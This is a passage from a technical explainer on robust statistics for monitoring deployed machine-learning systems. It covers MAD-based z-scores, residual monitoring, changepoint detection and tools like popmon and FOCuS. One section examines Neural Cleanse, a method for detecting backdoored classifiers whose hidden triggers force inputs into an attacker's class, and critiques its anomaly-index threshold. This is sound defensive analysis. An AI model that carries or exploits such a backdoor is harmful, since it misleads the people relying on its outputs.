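Ties can also hide a change in the spread itself. *Tests for scale changes based on pairwise differences* (2016) gives the example of a series that alternates between 1 and −1 for its first 60% and between 100 and −100 for the rest. A test that uses the first quartile of the pairwise distances, as *Qₙ* does, misses this hundredfold increase. In a long series like this, 26% of the pairs have equal values, so the first quartile is 0 with or without the later observations. The paper again uses a higher quantile to fix this, which produced a workable test with as few as 60 observations.

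### Skewed data

Response times vary further above the median than below it, which a single estimate of spread cannot capture. The exponential latencies from the previous section have a mean of 1,000 milliseconds, a median of 693 and a MAD of 481. The scaled MAD is therefore 713, and the three-standard-deviation rule sets its upper limit at 693 + 3 × 713 = 2,833 milliseconds. About 5.9% of ordinary requests take longer than that, over twenty times the false alarm rate for normal data. The lower limit is negative, so the rule can never flag an answer for arriving too fast, even if the system has started to return empty answers.

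*Qₙ* does not need an estimate of the centre, but it does not solve this problem. With the factor for normally distributed data, it estimates the spread at 638 milliseconds, and the rule flags even more of the ordinary requests.

One remedy is to use separate spreads for values above and below the median. For the slower half of requests, the median distance from the overall median is 693 milliseconds, which gives an upper limit of 3,776 milliseconds. About 2.3% of ordinary requests still exceed this limit, because the slow tail is heavier than that of a normal distribution. Each spread is also less precise because it uses only half the data.

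Taking logarithms works well when the logarithms are roughly symmetric. For exponential latencies, they are skewed in the opposite direction to the raw values, so the upper limit becomes about 21 seconds and the rule flags the fastest 2.3% of requests instead. An operator with plenty of clean data can skip the z-score and set the limits at high and low percentiles of the reference window. But estimating a limit that only one normal request in a thousand exceeds requires several thousand observations, and faults in the window must be rarer than one in a thousand.

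In a small sample it may be impossible to tell whether a distant value is a fault or part of a skewed distribution. Rousseeuw gives the logarithms of ten incomes, nine between 9.52 and 10.47 and one of 15.21. The highest has an ordinary z-score of 2.8 and a robust z-score of 31. But he points out that all ten could come from one skewed or long-tailed distribution, and that it would take a much bigger sample to tell.

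### The anomaly index of Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), a well-known method for finding backdoors in neural networks, depends on the MAD in difficult conditions, with few values, skewed data and a search for the most extreme case. A classifier has a backdoor if someone has altered it so that any input containing a hidden trigger, such as a small white square in an image, is assigned to a class the attacker chose. For each class, the method computes the smallest change that makes the model assign images of other classes to that class. A class with a backdoor should need an unusually small change.

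The method produces one size per class and compares the smallest with the rest:

anomaly index = (median size − smallest size) / (1.4826 × MAD)

This is a robust z-score with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues flag a model if the index exceeds 2. Their GitHub code includes sample output for a backdoored traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes. The median size is 64.47, the scaled MAD is 13.24 and the smallest size is 16.12, so the index is 3.65. In their experiments, all six backdoored models scored above 3 and their clean counterparts scored below 2.

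Wang and colleagues write that a value with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier. Later papers repeat this reading. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the whole model, and *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes the threshold as a 95% confidence interval that assumes normally distributed sizes.

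For a whole model the reading is wrong even if the sizes are normal. The probability that one clean class lies more than two standard deviations below the centre is 2.3%. But the index uses the smallest of all the sizes, so every class is another chance of a false alarm. With ten independent classes and a known centre and spread, the probability that at least one lies below the cut-off is

1 − 0.9772¹⁰ = 0.21

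The check would therefore flag about 21% of clean models with ten classes and 63% of those with 43. With only ten sizes, the MAD is an imprecise estimate of the spread, which tends to raise the rate further. Under the same idealised assumptions, a false alarm rate of 5% per model would require a cut-off of 2.57 for ten classes and 3.04 for 43.

The probability that a flagged model is clean depends on how common backdoors are, as well as on the false alarm rate. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor and the check always finds it. With ten classes, the check would flag about 21 of the 100 models, and only one of those would have a backdoor.

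Trigger sizes in real models do not behave like independent normal values either. With 1,283 classes, normal theory predicts that about 29 clean classes will fall beyond the cut-off of 2, yet the clean face-recognition model with that many classes scored below 2. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the sizes cannot be negative and have an asymmetric distribution, though they cite later work to support using the MAD on such data. In the backdoored version of that model, the check flagged 23 unaffected classes as well as the target class. Wang and colleagues consider these extra flags harmless because those classes are also easier than most to trigger. The cut-off is therefore a rule of thumb that worked in the original experiments, and its false alarm rate on other models is unknown.

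Qiu and colleagues prove that the Neural Cleanse index is useless for classifiers with two classes. Such a classifier gives only two sizes, and their median lies halfway between them. Both sizes are therefore equally far from the median, the MAD equals that distance, and the index is always 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67. The researchers also tested eight combinations of network and data set, each with a clean and an altered model. The check distinguished the two models in only one combination, and in two it flagged the clean model as well. Many altered models stay below the threshold, so a low index is not evidence that a model is clean. Qiu and colleagues nevertheless rate Neural Cleanse as the most robust of the three checks they examined.

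A user who wants a known false alarm rate could train many clean models of the same design and set the cut-off from their indices. This would avoid assuming a normal distribution, but it requires clean training data and far more computing than the check itself.

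## Measuring variability in residuals

A residual is an observed value minus the value a model predicted for it. In monitoring, the prediction can come from the deployed model or from a separate forecast.

A deployed model's prediction errors are residuals. If a model predicts that a patient will stay in hospital for four days and the patient stays for six, the residual is two days. Computing it requires the label, which here is the true length of stay.

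An operator can also forecast a monitored series, such as a chatbot's daily refusal rate, and record how far each day's value lies from the forecast. If the forecast is 5% and the chatbot refuses 6% of requests, the residual is one percentage point. Calculating the residual requires no labels, because the operator can read the observed value from the log at the end of the day.

### Why monitors test residuals

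Subtracting a forecast removes predictable variation that could hide an anomaly. Suppose a chatbot refuses about 5% of requests on weekdays and 9% at weekends, with random variation of 0.3 percentage points. One Wednesday it refuses 9%. Across all past days, the mean is 6.1% and the standard deviation is 1.8 points, so that Wednesday's z-score is only 1.6. But the forecast for a Wednesday is 5%, which leaves a residual of 4 points, or 13 times the random variation.

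Forecasting can also reduce dependence between readings. In *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams*, Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues (2019) explain that when a system logs data very often, one disturbance affects several readings in a row. Standard alarm rules, however, assume independent readings. If the forecasting model fits well, its residuals are roughly uncorrelated, although they are harder to interpret on a chart than the original values.

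*Time Series of Non-Additive Metrics* (2022) gives an example from portfolio monitoring in which the original metric usually crossed its control limits during a long monitoring period, but the residuals from a fitted model stayed within theirs. This is weak evidence for the model if it was fitted to the same data. A better test is whether later residuals also stay within the limits while conditions are normal.

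### When errors become more variable

A model can get much worse while its average error stays at zero. Suppose a model has these ten errors in the reference window:

1, −1, 0, 2, −2, 1, 0, −1, 1, −1

and these in the test window:

5, −4, 3, −6, 4, −5, 6, −3, 2, −2

Both sets of residuals have a mean and a median of 0, so a monitor that tracks only the mean or median raises no alarm. But the MAD rises from 1 to 4, and the mean squared error rises from 1.4 to 18. The mean squared error equals the squared average error plus the variance, so an operator who tracks only the average error misses the variance.

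The classical test for a change in spread compares variances. According to *Tests for scale changes based on pairwise differences*, a single outlier can cause this test to falsely detect a change in an otherwise stationary series, but more often outliers hide a real change. The paper replaces the variance with measures of spread that are less sensitive to outliers. One of these, the average distance between all pairs of observations, is almost as efficient as the standard deviation on normal data, and tests based on pairwise distances can detect changes more often than the variance test.

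### Spread from successive differences

The estimators in the previous section give inflated values if the level changes within the window. Differences between neighbouring observations largely avoid this problem. If two neighbours have the same level and independent noise with variance *σ*², the level cancels and the difference has a variance of 2*σ*². This gives the estimate

*σ*² = mean of (*xᵢ*₊₁ − *xᵢ*)² / 2

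*fastcpd* (2024), which describes software for finding changes, credits this estimator to Rice (1984). The estimator remains consistent when the level has change points, so it approaches the true variance as the series grows.

A fault can still distort the mean of the squares. The robust form uses the median instead. For normal data, 1.4826 times the median absolute difference estimates the standard deviation of the differences, and dividing by √2 converts that to *σ*:

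*σ* = (1.4826 / √2) × median |*xᵢ*₊₁ − *xᵢ*| = 1.048 × median |*xᵢ*₊₁ − *xᵢ*|

Consider again the ten days on which confidence dropped from about 80 to about 70:

80, 81, 79, 80, 82, 78, 70, 71, 69, 70

The absolute differences are 1, 2, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2 and 1. Their median is 2, so the estimate is 2.1, compared with an ordinary standard deviation of 5.3 and a scaled MAD of 4.4. The drop affects only the difference of 8.

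Within each level the standard deviation is about 1.2, so the estimate of 2.1 is still too high. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) uses a version that first subtracts the median of the signed differences, which gives 1.05 here. The gap between the two results shows how rough an estimate from nine differences is.

A slow change of level also has little effect on the robust difference estimate. If the level rises by 0.1 a day for 100 days and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.2, the ordinary standard deviation is about 3.1, but the robust difference estimate rises by less than 1%. For steeper trends, *Fast and Optimal Inference for Change Points in Piecewise Polynomials via Differencing* (2023) takes differences of differences. For a straight-line trend, it averages the squares of *xᵢ*₊₂ − 2*xᵢ*₊₁ + *xᵢ* and divides by 6.

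Differencing lowers the breakdown point. An isolated fault corrupts two differences, one on each side, so faults on about a quarter of the days can corrupt half of the differences. A long run of equal faults does less damage because it corrupts only the differences at its start and end.

The method also fails when neighbouring observations are correlated. If their correlation is *ρ*, the variance of a difference is 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*), and the estimate is *σ*√(1 − *ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5, this is 71% of the true standard deviation. A cut-off of 3 estimated standard deviations is then only 2.1 true standard deviations, which raises the false alarm rate for normally distributed data from 0.27% to 3.4%.

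McGonigle and Cho (2022), in *Robust multiscale estimation of time-average variance for time series segmentation*, argue that a single noise estimate may be inappropriate for dependent data. They estimate the noise separately for each section length they compare, using an estimator that is robust to shifts in the mean. *Optimal Difference-based Variance Estimators in Time Series* (2021) also covers difference-based estimators for dependent data.

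Heavy tails cause a similar underestimate. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* reports simulations of series with 300 observations and two changes of level. A detector that used the robust difference estimate found the right number of changes in 99 of 100 series with normal noise, but in only 29 with Laplace noise, where it found nearly five changes on average. When given the true variance of the Laplace noise, it was right in 63, so the poor estimate caused many of the errors.

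The paper's remedy was to estimate the level at each point with a moving median and compute the variance of the residuals. In all 100 series, this worked as well as knowing the true variance. However, the window has to be shorter than the shortest stretch between changes.

### Removing trend and season

Before testing residuals, the software has to estimate the trend and season without also fitting the anomalies. STL, a common method for splitting a series into trend, season and remainder, can fail to do this. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to a simulated series with long anomalies, parts of the anomalies ended up in the estimated trend and season.

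Their own method, STAD (Seasonal Trend Anomaly Detection), extends the repeated biweight fits described earlier. It assumes a polynomial trend, a seasonal pattern of known length and independent normal noise. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the noise from the interquartile range of the successive differences, divided by 1.349 × √2.
2. Subtract from each observation the one a whole number of seasons earlier. The season cancels, and a trend remains.
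3. Divide the series into segments, take every other one, and choose a short piece at random from each. Fit the trend to these pieces with the biweight.
4. Repeat step 3, by default 20 times for each combination of piece length and polynomial degree. Keep the trend that gives the lowest cost in the search for anomalies, with a penalty for higher degrees.
5. Subtract the trend and estimate the season with the biweight, separately for each position in the cycle. Then refine both estimates once.
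6. Search the residuals for point anomalies and for collective anomalies, which are runs of observations with a shifted level.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their conditions and with suitable settings, each sample has at least an even chance of avoiding every collective anomaly. With 20 samples, the chance that all of them fail is then less than one in a million.

To balance fit against complexity, the final search flags a single point if doing so reduces the sum of squared residuals by more than 3*σ*² log *n*, and a run if doing so reduces the sum by more than 4*σ*² log *n*. In a series of 5,000 observations, a single point must therefore deviate by about 5.1*σ* to be flagged, while a run of 100 needs an average deviation of only 0.58*σ*.

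Zhang and colleagues tested STAD on simulated series of 5,000 observations with noise of standard deviation 1. They counted a result as correct only if STAD found the right number of anomalies and placed each start and end within eight observations of its true position. They compared STAD with a version that knew the true trend and seasonal pattern, and chose the size of each anomaly so that this version would succeed slightly more than 90% of the time.

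| Length of the anomaly, share of series | Size of the anomaly | STAD correct | Correct with trend and season known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.24 | 90.3% | 91.8% |
| 15% | 1.20 | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| 26% | 1.19 | 90.3% | 92.0% |
| 30% | 1.19 | 77.0% | 91.2% |
| 34% | 1.18 | 56.5% | 92.6% |

STAD loses little accuracy until an anomaly covers more than a quarter of the series. It also needs several complete seasonal cycles, since its accuracy was 89% with five cycles in the data and 2% with just over three. An operator whose data follows a weekly pattern should therefore have at least five weeks of it.

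Zhang and colleagues' simulations match STAD's assumptions and include no rival methods. Their real example uses 1,344 half-hourly electricity export prices from April and May 2025. STAD found three collective anomalies, at least two of which coincided with very high wind generation. An earlier method that assumes a constant baseline flagged many more, mostly because of the daily cycle. But the researchers had raised STAD's penalties to seven and eight times their defaults for these data, a choice that would be difficult for an operator without a known event to check against.

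STAD is also better suited to cleaning a reference window than to live alarms. Its theoretical guarantee requires normal stretches before, between and after the anomalies, each more than three times as long as the longest anomaly, so it does not cover an anomaly that is still in progress. STAD is designed to detect only changes in level, not errors that become more variable around the same average.

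### A two-channel detector

*Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a detector for live monitoring of a model's errors. It has separate channels for outliers and lasting changes, and both channels need labels.

The software first fits a robust regression to a window of data and computes the mean and standard deviation of the residuals. It sets a warning level at two standard deviations above the mean and an outlier level at 2.6. It waits for the next observation before classifying each new error. If an error exceeds the warning level but the next one does not, the first channel removes it, and labels it an outlier if it also exceeded the outlier level.

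All other errors go to the second channel, which updates a weighted average:

*S* ← (1 − *τ*)*S* + *τ*(*R* − *R̄*)

Here *R* is the latest absolute error, *R̄* is the average absolute error since the last reset, and *τ* determines how quickly older values lose weight. The detector reports concept drift when *S* rises above its lowest past value by more than a fraction of the recent average error, so the threshold adapts to the stream. After an alarm, the software refits the regression and resets the detector.

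Suppose the average absolute error has been 1 and errors jump to 3. With *τ* = 0.1, and ignoring the small change in *R̄*, *S* rises from 0 to 0.20, 0.38 and then 0.54, so a threshold of 0.5 triggers an alarm at the third large error. A single error of 3 would never enter the second channel. But in a run of five faulty readings, the first four enter it and can look like drift, because only the fifth is followed by a normal reading.

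The first channel uses the ordinary standard deviation of the residuals, which outliers can inflate. A robust regression limits the influence of outliers on its coefficients, so their residuals stay large. In the simulated data, the noise has a variance of 0.001 and the outliers have a typical size of 0.5 to 1. If outliers make up 2% of the window, the standard deviation is about 3.6 times too large. The detector can still find outliers of that size, but it may miss smaller ones. Using a scaled MAD of the residuals instead would largely solve this.

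Wang and colleagues tested the detector on synthetic streams of 50,000 observations, in which the true regression coefficients changed every 1,000 observations, sometimes suddenly and sometimes gradually. They added outliers at different rates and compared their detector with four others, each combined with five robust regression methods. In their charts, the other detectors became less precise as outliers became more common, while the new one kept a higher score for finding drift.

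The evidence on prediction error is less clear. Wang and colleagues write that their detector consistently achieves the lowest error, but its error was lowest or tied for lowest in 18 of the 30 comparisons in their table. With Huber regression and sudden changes, it had the highest error of the five detectors (2.7%) at an outlier rate of 1% and the lowest (0.12%) at 2%. With Θ-IPOD, a regression method that estimates a separate offset for each outlier, its error was lowest or tied for lowest in all six comparisons.

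The error measure also leaves out the observations that a detector flags. A detector can therefore score better by flagging difficult cases, without improving the predictions. The new detector had a clear advantage on five of seven real data sets, but none of the seven has a record of when drift occurred.

### Alerts in popmon

popmon, an open-source package from ING Bank, is an example of residual monitoring in practice. It divides data into time slots, such as weeks, and computes summaries of each feature in each slot. For each summary it then computes an ordinary z-score against the reference data, which Brugman, Sostak and colleagues (2022), in *popmon*, call the normalised residual or "pull". The "forecast" here is simply the reference mean, so the score removes no trend or season. By default, a pull beyond 4 in either direction gives a yellow alert and a pull beyond 7 a red one. The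 wide limits reduce false alarms when popmon checks many summaries. They also allow for tails heavier than those of a normal distribution, which Brugman and colleagues consider typical.

popmon's *Main concepts* explains that the reference mean and standard deviation are taken across time slots. A user can track the median of each week's data, which resists faulty records within a week. But a week of faulty data still distorts the baseline.

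The default reference is the whole data set, including the slot under test, so z-scores cannot exceed the limit derived earlier, (*n* − 1)/√*n*. A yellow alert requires at least 18 slots and a red one at least 51. With weekly slots, a report on less than a year of data may be unable to show a red alert, however bad one week was.

Users can instead choose a separate data set, all preceding slots, or a rolling window (ten slots by default) as the reference. The limit no longer applies because the reference excludes the slot under test, but earlier faults in the reference still affect the pull. If the rolling window held the ten days that include the faulty reading of 40, a new reading of 30 would have a pull of only −3.6 and get a green light.

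### When the forecast absorbs the shift

The main objection to monitoring residuals is that a flexible forecast adjusts to the new level, so the shift disappears from the residuals. Larsen and colleagues describe this for a forecast that puts each reading's distance from the mean at a fraction *φ* of the previous reading's distance. After the level shifts by *τ*, the first residual averages *τ* and each later one averages (1 − *φ*)*τ*. If *φ* is 0.8 and the level falls by 10, the residuals average −10 on the first day and −2 from then on. An alarm rule that looks at one residual at a time may have only one good chance to detect the fall.

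To keep a forecast from absorbing the shift it should reveal, the usual approach is to fit it only to past data and limit how fast it can adapt. Suppose a series stays at 80 for five days and at 70 for the next five. A straight line fitted to all ten days leaves residuals of at most about 4.2 in size. A line fitted to only the first five days forecasts 80 for the sixth, which leaves a residual of −10.

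The software can control how quickly it adapts by moving each forecast by a fixed share of the latest residual. With a share of 0.5, the residual shrinks from −10 to −0.6 by the fifth day after the fall, but with a share of 0.05, it is still −8.1. The software can also cap each update, as Huber's *ψ* does, so that one extreme fault cannot move the forecast far.

A slow forecast also lags behind harmless trends. If the level rises steadily by 0.1 a day, the residual settles at 0.2 when the newest value has a share of 0.5 in the forecast, and at 2 when its share is 0.05. The operator therefore has to decide how fast a change must be to warrant an alarm.

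Larsen and colleagues keep the forecast and change the test instead. For each possible start date in a moving window, their method combines the later residuals, weighting them to match the expected pattern of one large residual followed by smaller ones. A longer window makes small shifts easier to detect but requires a higher threshold, which delays alarms for large shifts. In simulations, the method performed about as well as a standard chart that accumulates residuals and identified the correct date of the shift more often. Its derivation assumes the operator knows the parameters of the forecasting model.

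Limiting adaptation speed does not help if the shift is slower than the limit, and a rolling baseline has the same problem. Brugman and colleagues did not expect a rolling reference to detect the gradual drift in one of their synthetic data sets. They trained a classifier on the first 10% of the data and kept that portion as a fixed reference. popmon then detected the drift as a change in the correlation between the classifier's predictions and the true labels.

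## Telling an outlier from a shift

A robust estimate limits the influence of any minority of the data, whether it consists of logging faults or requests that the system has started to handle badly. Many harmful shifts affect only a minority of requests, so they can look like a few outliers if an operator summarises the test window with a median.

### Shifts that affect a minority of requests

Suppose request scores usually follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A fault then raises the scores of 10% of requests by 10. The mean rises by 0.1 × 10 = 1. Half of all scores lie below the new median *m*, and almost none of these are raised scores, so 0.9Φ(*m*) ≈ 0.5 and *m* ≈ 0.14.

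In a test window of 100 requests, the standard error is 0.1 for the mean and 0.125 for the median. The mean moves by 10 standard errors and the median by only 1.1, which is within its ordinary variation. Huber's estimate moves by 1.8 standard errors. The biweight estimate does not move, because the affected scores lie beyond its cut-off. Among estimates of spread, the standard deviation rises from 1 to 3.2, but the scaled MAD rises only to 1.1.

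A larger window makes the median more sensitive. With 1,000 requests, the same change moves it by 3.5 standard errors. But some faults affect far fewer requests. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. InfoQ (2025) reports that the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The bug could have moved the median of a normally distributed quality score by at most 0.01 standard deviations at first and 0.24 in the worst hour. Detecting a movement of 0.01 standard deviations at three standard errors takes about 140,000 requests.

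Ordinary averages also dilute a change that affects few requests. In *A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) simulated loan decisions in which the correct answer gradually changed for one randomly chosen subgroup. They trained a decision tree on 10,000 records and monitored it over 200 batches of 1,000 new records each. Four common detectors, which track either the error rate or the distance between errors, were nearly perfect when the subgroup made up about 10% of the data or more. None gave satisfactory results for smaller subgroups, where they missed changes rather than raising false alarms. In one example, accuracy in a subgroup of 2% fell to zero while overall accuracy fell by only about 2%.

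One remedy is to monitor subgroups separately. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) identifies subgroups during training and then tracks the model's performance in each, which reveals changes that don't show in the overall figures. The operator still has to choose a statistic for each subgroup, and a fault may affect requests outside all the predefined subgroups.

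### A robust reference and a sensitive test

The operator can use a different statistic for each window. The reference window needs robust estimates, because faults in it would otherwise distort the baseline, while the test window needs a statistic that responds even when only a minority of values are unusual.

One such statistic is the number of requests in the test window whose robust z-scores exceed 3.5 in absolute value. For normal data, a window of 100 requests contains 0.05 such requests on average, and only about one window in 1,000 contains two or more. After the change that affects 10% of requests, the count is about 10.

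Comparing new requests with a reference window only works if the baseline is robust, since old faults would otherwise mask the change. If 10% of the window consists of faults that lie 10 standard deviations above the rest, as the newly affected requests do, the ordinary mean and standard deviation put the upper limit at 12.1 standard deviations, so most of the affected requests would pass. The median and scaled MAD put the limit at about 4.2, which nearly all of them exceed.

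The expected count depends heavily on the tails of the distribution. For Laplace data, 2.7 requests in 100 lie beyond the same cut-off when the system is working properly, more than fifty times as many as for normally distributed data. An operator should therefore estimate the expected count from the reference window, after removing known faults.

Counting also works poorly for small changes in every score. If all scores rise by half a standard deviation, the mean moves by 5 standard errors and the median by 4, but the expected count rises only from 0.05 to 0.14. The count can therefore supplement an estimate of level but not replace it.

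A more serious objection is that a sensitive statistic also reacts to logging faults. One record that is wrong by 100 standard deviations moves the mean of 100 requests by one standard deviation, as much as the real change did. The count is less vulnerable because one wrong record adds only one to it, however extreme the value. But if the logging software corrupts ten records, the count is 10, the same as after a real change to ten requests.

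An operator cannot tell an outlier from a shift using the numbers from a single window, and has to see whether the change persists. Suppose logging faults affect 2% of hourly windows independently. If every abnormal window triggered an alarm, faults alone would set one off about every two days. Requiring two abnormal windows in a row reduces this to about once in 100 days, but delays the alarm for a real shift by an hour.

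However, faults are often not independent, because a broken logger usually stays broken until somebody repairs it. *Robust tests for parameter change in conditionally heteroscedastic time series models* (2025) points out that the same event often produces both outliers and a shift. For example, a software update might corrupt the log for an hour and permanently change the model's answers.

Persistence also cannot show what caused a change. In the sessions reported in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), practitioners detected distribution shifts easily but struggled to tell technical failures from harmless shifts. They relied on people who knew about events such as marketing campaigns.

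### Changepoints with a capped loss

A rule such as "two abnormal windows in a row" needs a justification for the number two. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016), in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, provide a method from which such a number follows. A changepoint is a time at which the level of a series changes. The method divides the series into segments, each with its own level *θ*, and gives every observation the loss

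min((*y* − *θ*)², *K*²)

This loss equals the ordinary squared loss within a distance *K* of the level and stays at *K*² beyond that distance. Fearnhead and Rigaill call it the biweight loss, although Tukey's biweight levels off smoothly. The software finds the segmentation with the lowest total loss, after adding a penalty *β* for each changepoint.

Without a cap on the loss, a single outlier can create two false changepoints, one on each side of it. If an outlier shares a segment with another observation, at least one of the two must differ from the segment's level by at least half the gap between them. With an unbounded loss function, the segment's loss therefore grows without limit as the outlier moves away. Putting the outlier in its own segment reduces its loss to zero and adds at most two changepoints, each with a penalty of *β*. Once the outlier is extreme enough, isolating it must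 give a lower total of loss plus penalties.

Fearnhead and Rigaill use this argument to prove that no unbounded loss is robust to arbitrarily extreme outliers. The result applies to Huber's loss, even though it works well for estimating a single level.

For a series of 1,000 observations with a noise standard deviation of 1 and *β* = 2 ln 1,000 = 13.8, isolating an outlier adds 2*β* = 27.6 to the penalty. With the squared loss, an outlier gets its own segment if it lies more than about 5.3 standard deviations from the level. With Huber's loss at its usual setting, written on the same scale, this threshold rises to about 10.9 standard deviations. With *K* = 3, the capped loss never exceeds 9, so a single outlier never gets its own segment.

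*Bernstein Polynomial Processes for Continuous Time Change Detection* (2025) instead recommends a noise distribution with heavy tails. The resulting loss grows very slowly but has no upper limit. With three degrees of freedom and the same penalty, an outlier would have to lie about 55 units of scale away to justify two changepoints. That threshold is high enough for many logs, but a misplaced decimal point in a precise measurement can exceed it.

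### How many abnormal values make a shift

The same costs determine how long a run of abnormal values must be to count as a shift. Suppose *m* consecutive values lie far from the old level and close to one another, after which the series returns to normal. Treating them as outliers costs 9*m*. Giving them their own segment requires two changepoints and costs 27.6, plus a small loss for noise. The separate segment is cheaper if

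9*m* > 27.6, or *m* > 3.07

so about four consecutive values are needed.

A run at the live end of the series has not ended, so it needs only one changepoint to form a new segment. The condition is then 9*m* > 13.8, or *m* > 1.54, so two values are enough. In general, the run must be longer than 2*β*/*K*² inside a series and *β*/*K*² at its end.

A changepoint based on two values is provisional. If the third value returns to normal, treating the two abnormal values as outliers gives a cost of 18, which is lower than the cost of any segmentation with a changepoint. The software then withdraws the changepoint, although the operator may already have received an alarm.

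Smaller shifts take longer runs of values to detect. When the level changes by one standard deviation, each new value adds on average at most about 1 to the cost of keeping the old level, so a typical detection at the live end takes at least 14 values. An operator can also set the penalty from the desired run length. With *K* = 3, a penalty of 45 requires at least six values at the live end.

For the software to report a shift, the values in a run must also be close to one another. Suppose a series with a level of 80 and a standard deviation of 1 contains four consecutive readings of 40, 0, 65 and 20. Treated as outliers, they have a total loss of 36. In a segment of their own, at most one of them can lie near the segment's level, so the total is at least 54.6 (a loss of 27 plus 27.6 in penalties), and the software treats them as outliers. Readings of 70, 71, 69 and 70 also have a loss of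 36 as outliers, but in their own segment the total is 29.6 (a loss of 2 plus 27.6 in penalties), so the software reports a shift.

Older robust tests often cannot make this distinction. They estimate one level for the whole series, cap each residual and add up the results. All eight readings above would contribute the same capped value, so the scattered faults would provide as much evidence of a change as the consistent readings.

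Agreement does not protect against faults that repeat the same value. If a broken logger records 0 for several hours, the method reports a shift. That report may still be useful because the logger needs repair, but it is not evidence about the model.

If an operator applies the method to individual requests, it also has the blind spot described at the start of this section. When a change affects a random 10% of requests, the affected ones are scattered among normal ones and rarely form a run, so the software treats them as outliers. Operators can avoid this by computing a sensitive statistic for each window and then looking for changepoints in the series of results.

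For example, an operator could compute the mean score of 100 requests every hour. The change to 10% of requests moves each hourly mean by 10 standard errors, and two such hours are enough for a changepoint. A single extreme logging fault can move an hourly mean just as far, but the next hour's mean is normal, so no changepoint remains.

### Tests of the capped loss

Fearnhead and Rigaill compared methods on six simulated scenarios with 150 to 2,048 observations and noise ranging from heavy-tailed to nearly normal. They set *K* to three times a robust estimate of the noise. With heavy-tailed noise, the capped loss estimated the changing level more accurately than the other methods in almost all scenarios. With nearly normal noise, it usually lost little accuracy.

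It did poorly in one scenario, where the series alternated between two levels and the segments were barely longer than the minimum length. The software could fit one level reasonably well and treat every second segment as outliers. The results were more mixed on a measure of overlap between the estimated and true segments, and Huber's loss did best across the scenarios.

The tests on real data show how long the method can take to detect a change. A probe lowered into a borehole measures the surrounding rock, and its readings change abruptly when it enters a new layer. At times the probe malfunctions and gives several very low readings in a row. Fearnhead and Rigaill set *K* to twice the noise standard deviation and *β* to 70 times the noise variance, a high penalty needed because neighbouring readings were correlated. By the formula above, a new segment then needs at least 18 readings. In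 a simulated live analysis, the method detected most changes after 21 to 27 readings and a less pronounced one after 40. On the complete series, it found all the obvious changes and reported none where the outliers clustered.

They also tested whether removing outliers first would work as well as capping the loss. They simulated DNA measurements with 4,000 points and ten changes per series, using noise from real data. Overall, the capped loss on the raw data gave a better balance of true and false detections than a standard cleaning step followed by the squared loss, though its advantage was slight when the changes were largest.

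In another test, people walked around a Wi-Fi device before somebody tampered with it 22 minutes in. In all six series shown, the method detected the tampering and nothing else. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the six series were selected from 90 and come from one experiment with one event.

### FOCuS and live monitoring

A live monitor has to update its result quickly after each observation. A classic method, which the statistician Ewan Page published in 1954, keeps a running total of the evidence for a change of an assumed size *μ*:

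*S* ← max(0, *S* + *μ*(*x* − *μ*/2))

Here *x* is the latest observation's distance from the normal level, in standard deviations. The monitor raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold. The weakness is that the operator has to guess *μ*. If the true change is 0.8 and the operator sets *μ* to 2, each observation adds 2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.4 on average, so evidence hardly accumulates. With the correct value of 0.8, each observation adds 0.32 on average.

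*Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics* (Romano, Eckley and colleagues, 2021) presents FOCuS, an algorithm that computes this total for all values of *μ* at once. Each possible start time for the change gives a quadratic function of *μ*. FOCuS keeps only the quadratics that are highest for some value of *μ*, because the others can never become the highest again. After a million observations without a change, it stores on average fewer than 15 quadratics for increases and fewer than 15 for decreases. It can process a million observations in less than a second on an ordinary computer.

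One version of FOCuS estimates the normal level from a reference window, and another keeps estimating it from the incoming data. In simulations with 100,000 observations before the change, the version that kept updating its estimate detected changes much sooner when the reference window had only 1,000 observations. When the window had 100,000, the version that relied on it was better at detecting very small changes.

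The robust version, R-FOCuS, uses the capped loss. Romano and colleagues have no proof that it always needs little computation, but in their tests the computation per observation also grew slowly. They compared it with Numenta HTM, a neural network for finding anomalies, on processor-use data from Amazon servers. Experts had marked the true anomalies, and each method could use the first 15% of a series for tuning.

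| Method | Precision | Recall | False detections | Time for 3,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-FOCuS | 0.58 | 0.82 | 7 | about 2 milliseconds |
| Numenta HTM | 0.50 | 0.76 | 13 | about 4 minutes |

The paper's text swaps the usual definitions of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true anomalies found), so it is unclear which figure is which, but R-FOCuS scores higher on both. Numenta HTM detected most anomalies slightly faster. The scoring was generous, since in a series of 3,000 observations it counted a detection as correct if it fell within 150 observations of the anomaly, even before the anomaly occurred.

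### Limits for any robust detector

Better algorithms cannot remove the conflict between ignoring faults and noticing shifts. *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a live series in which the mean of the clean observations changes once and, under Huber's contamination model, a share of up to *ε* is contaminated. It proves that some changes are too small for any detector to find reliably, however long it waits.

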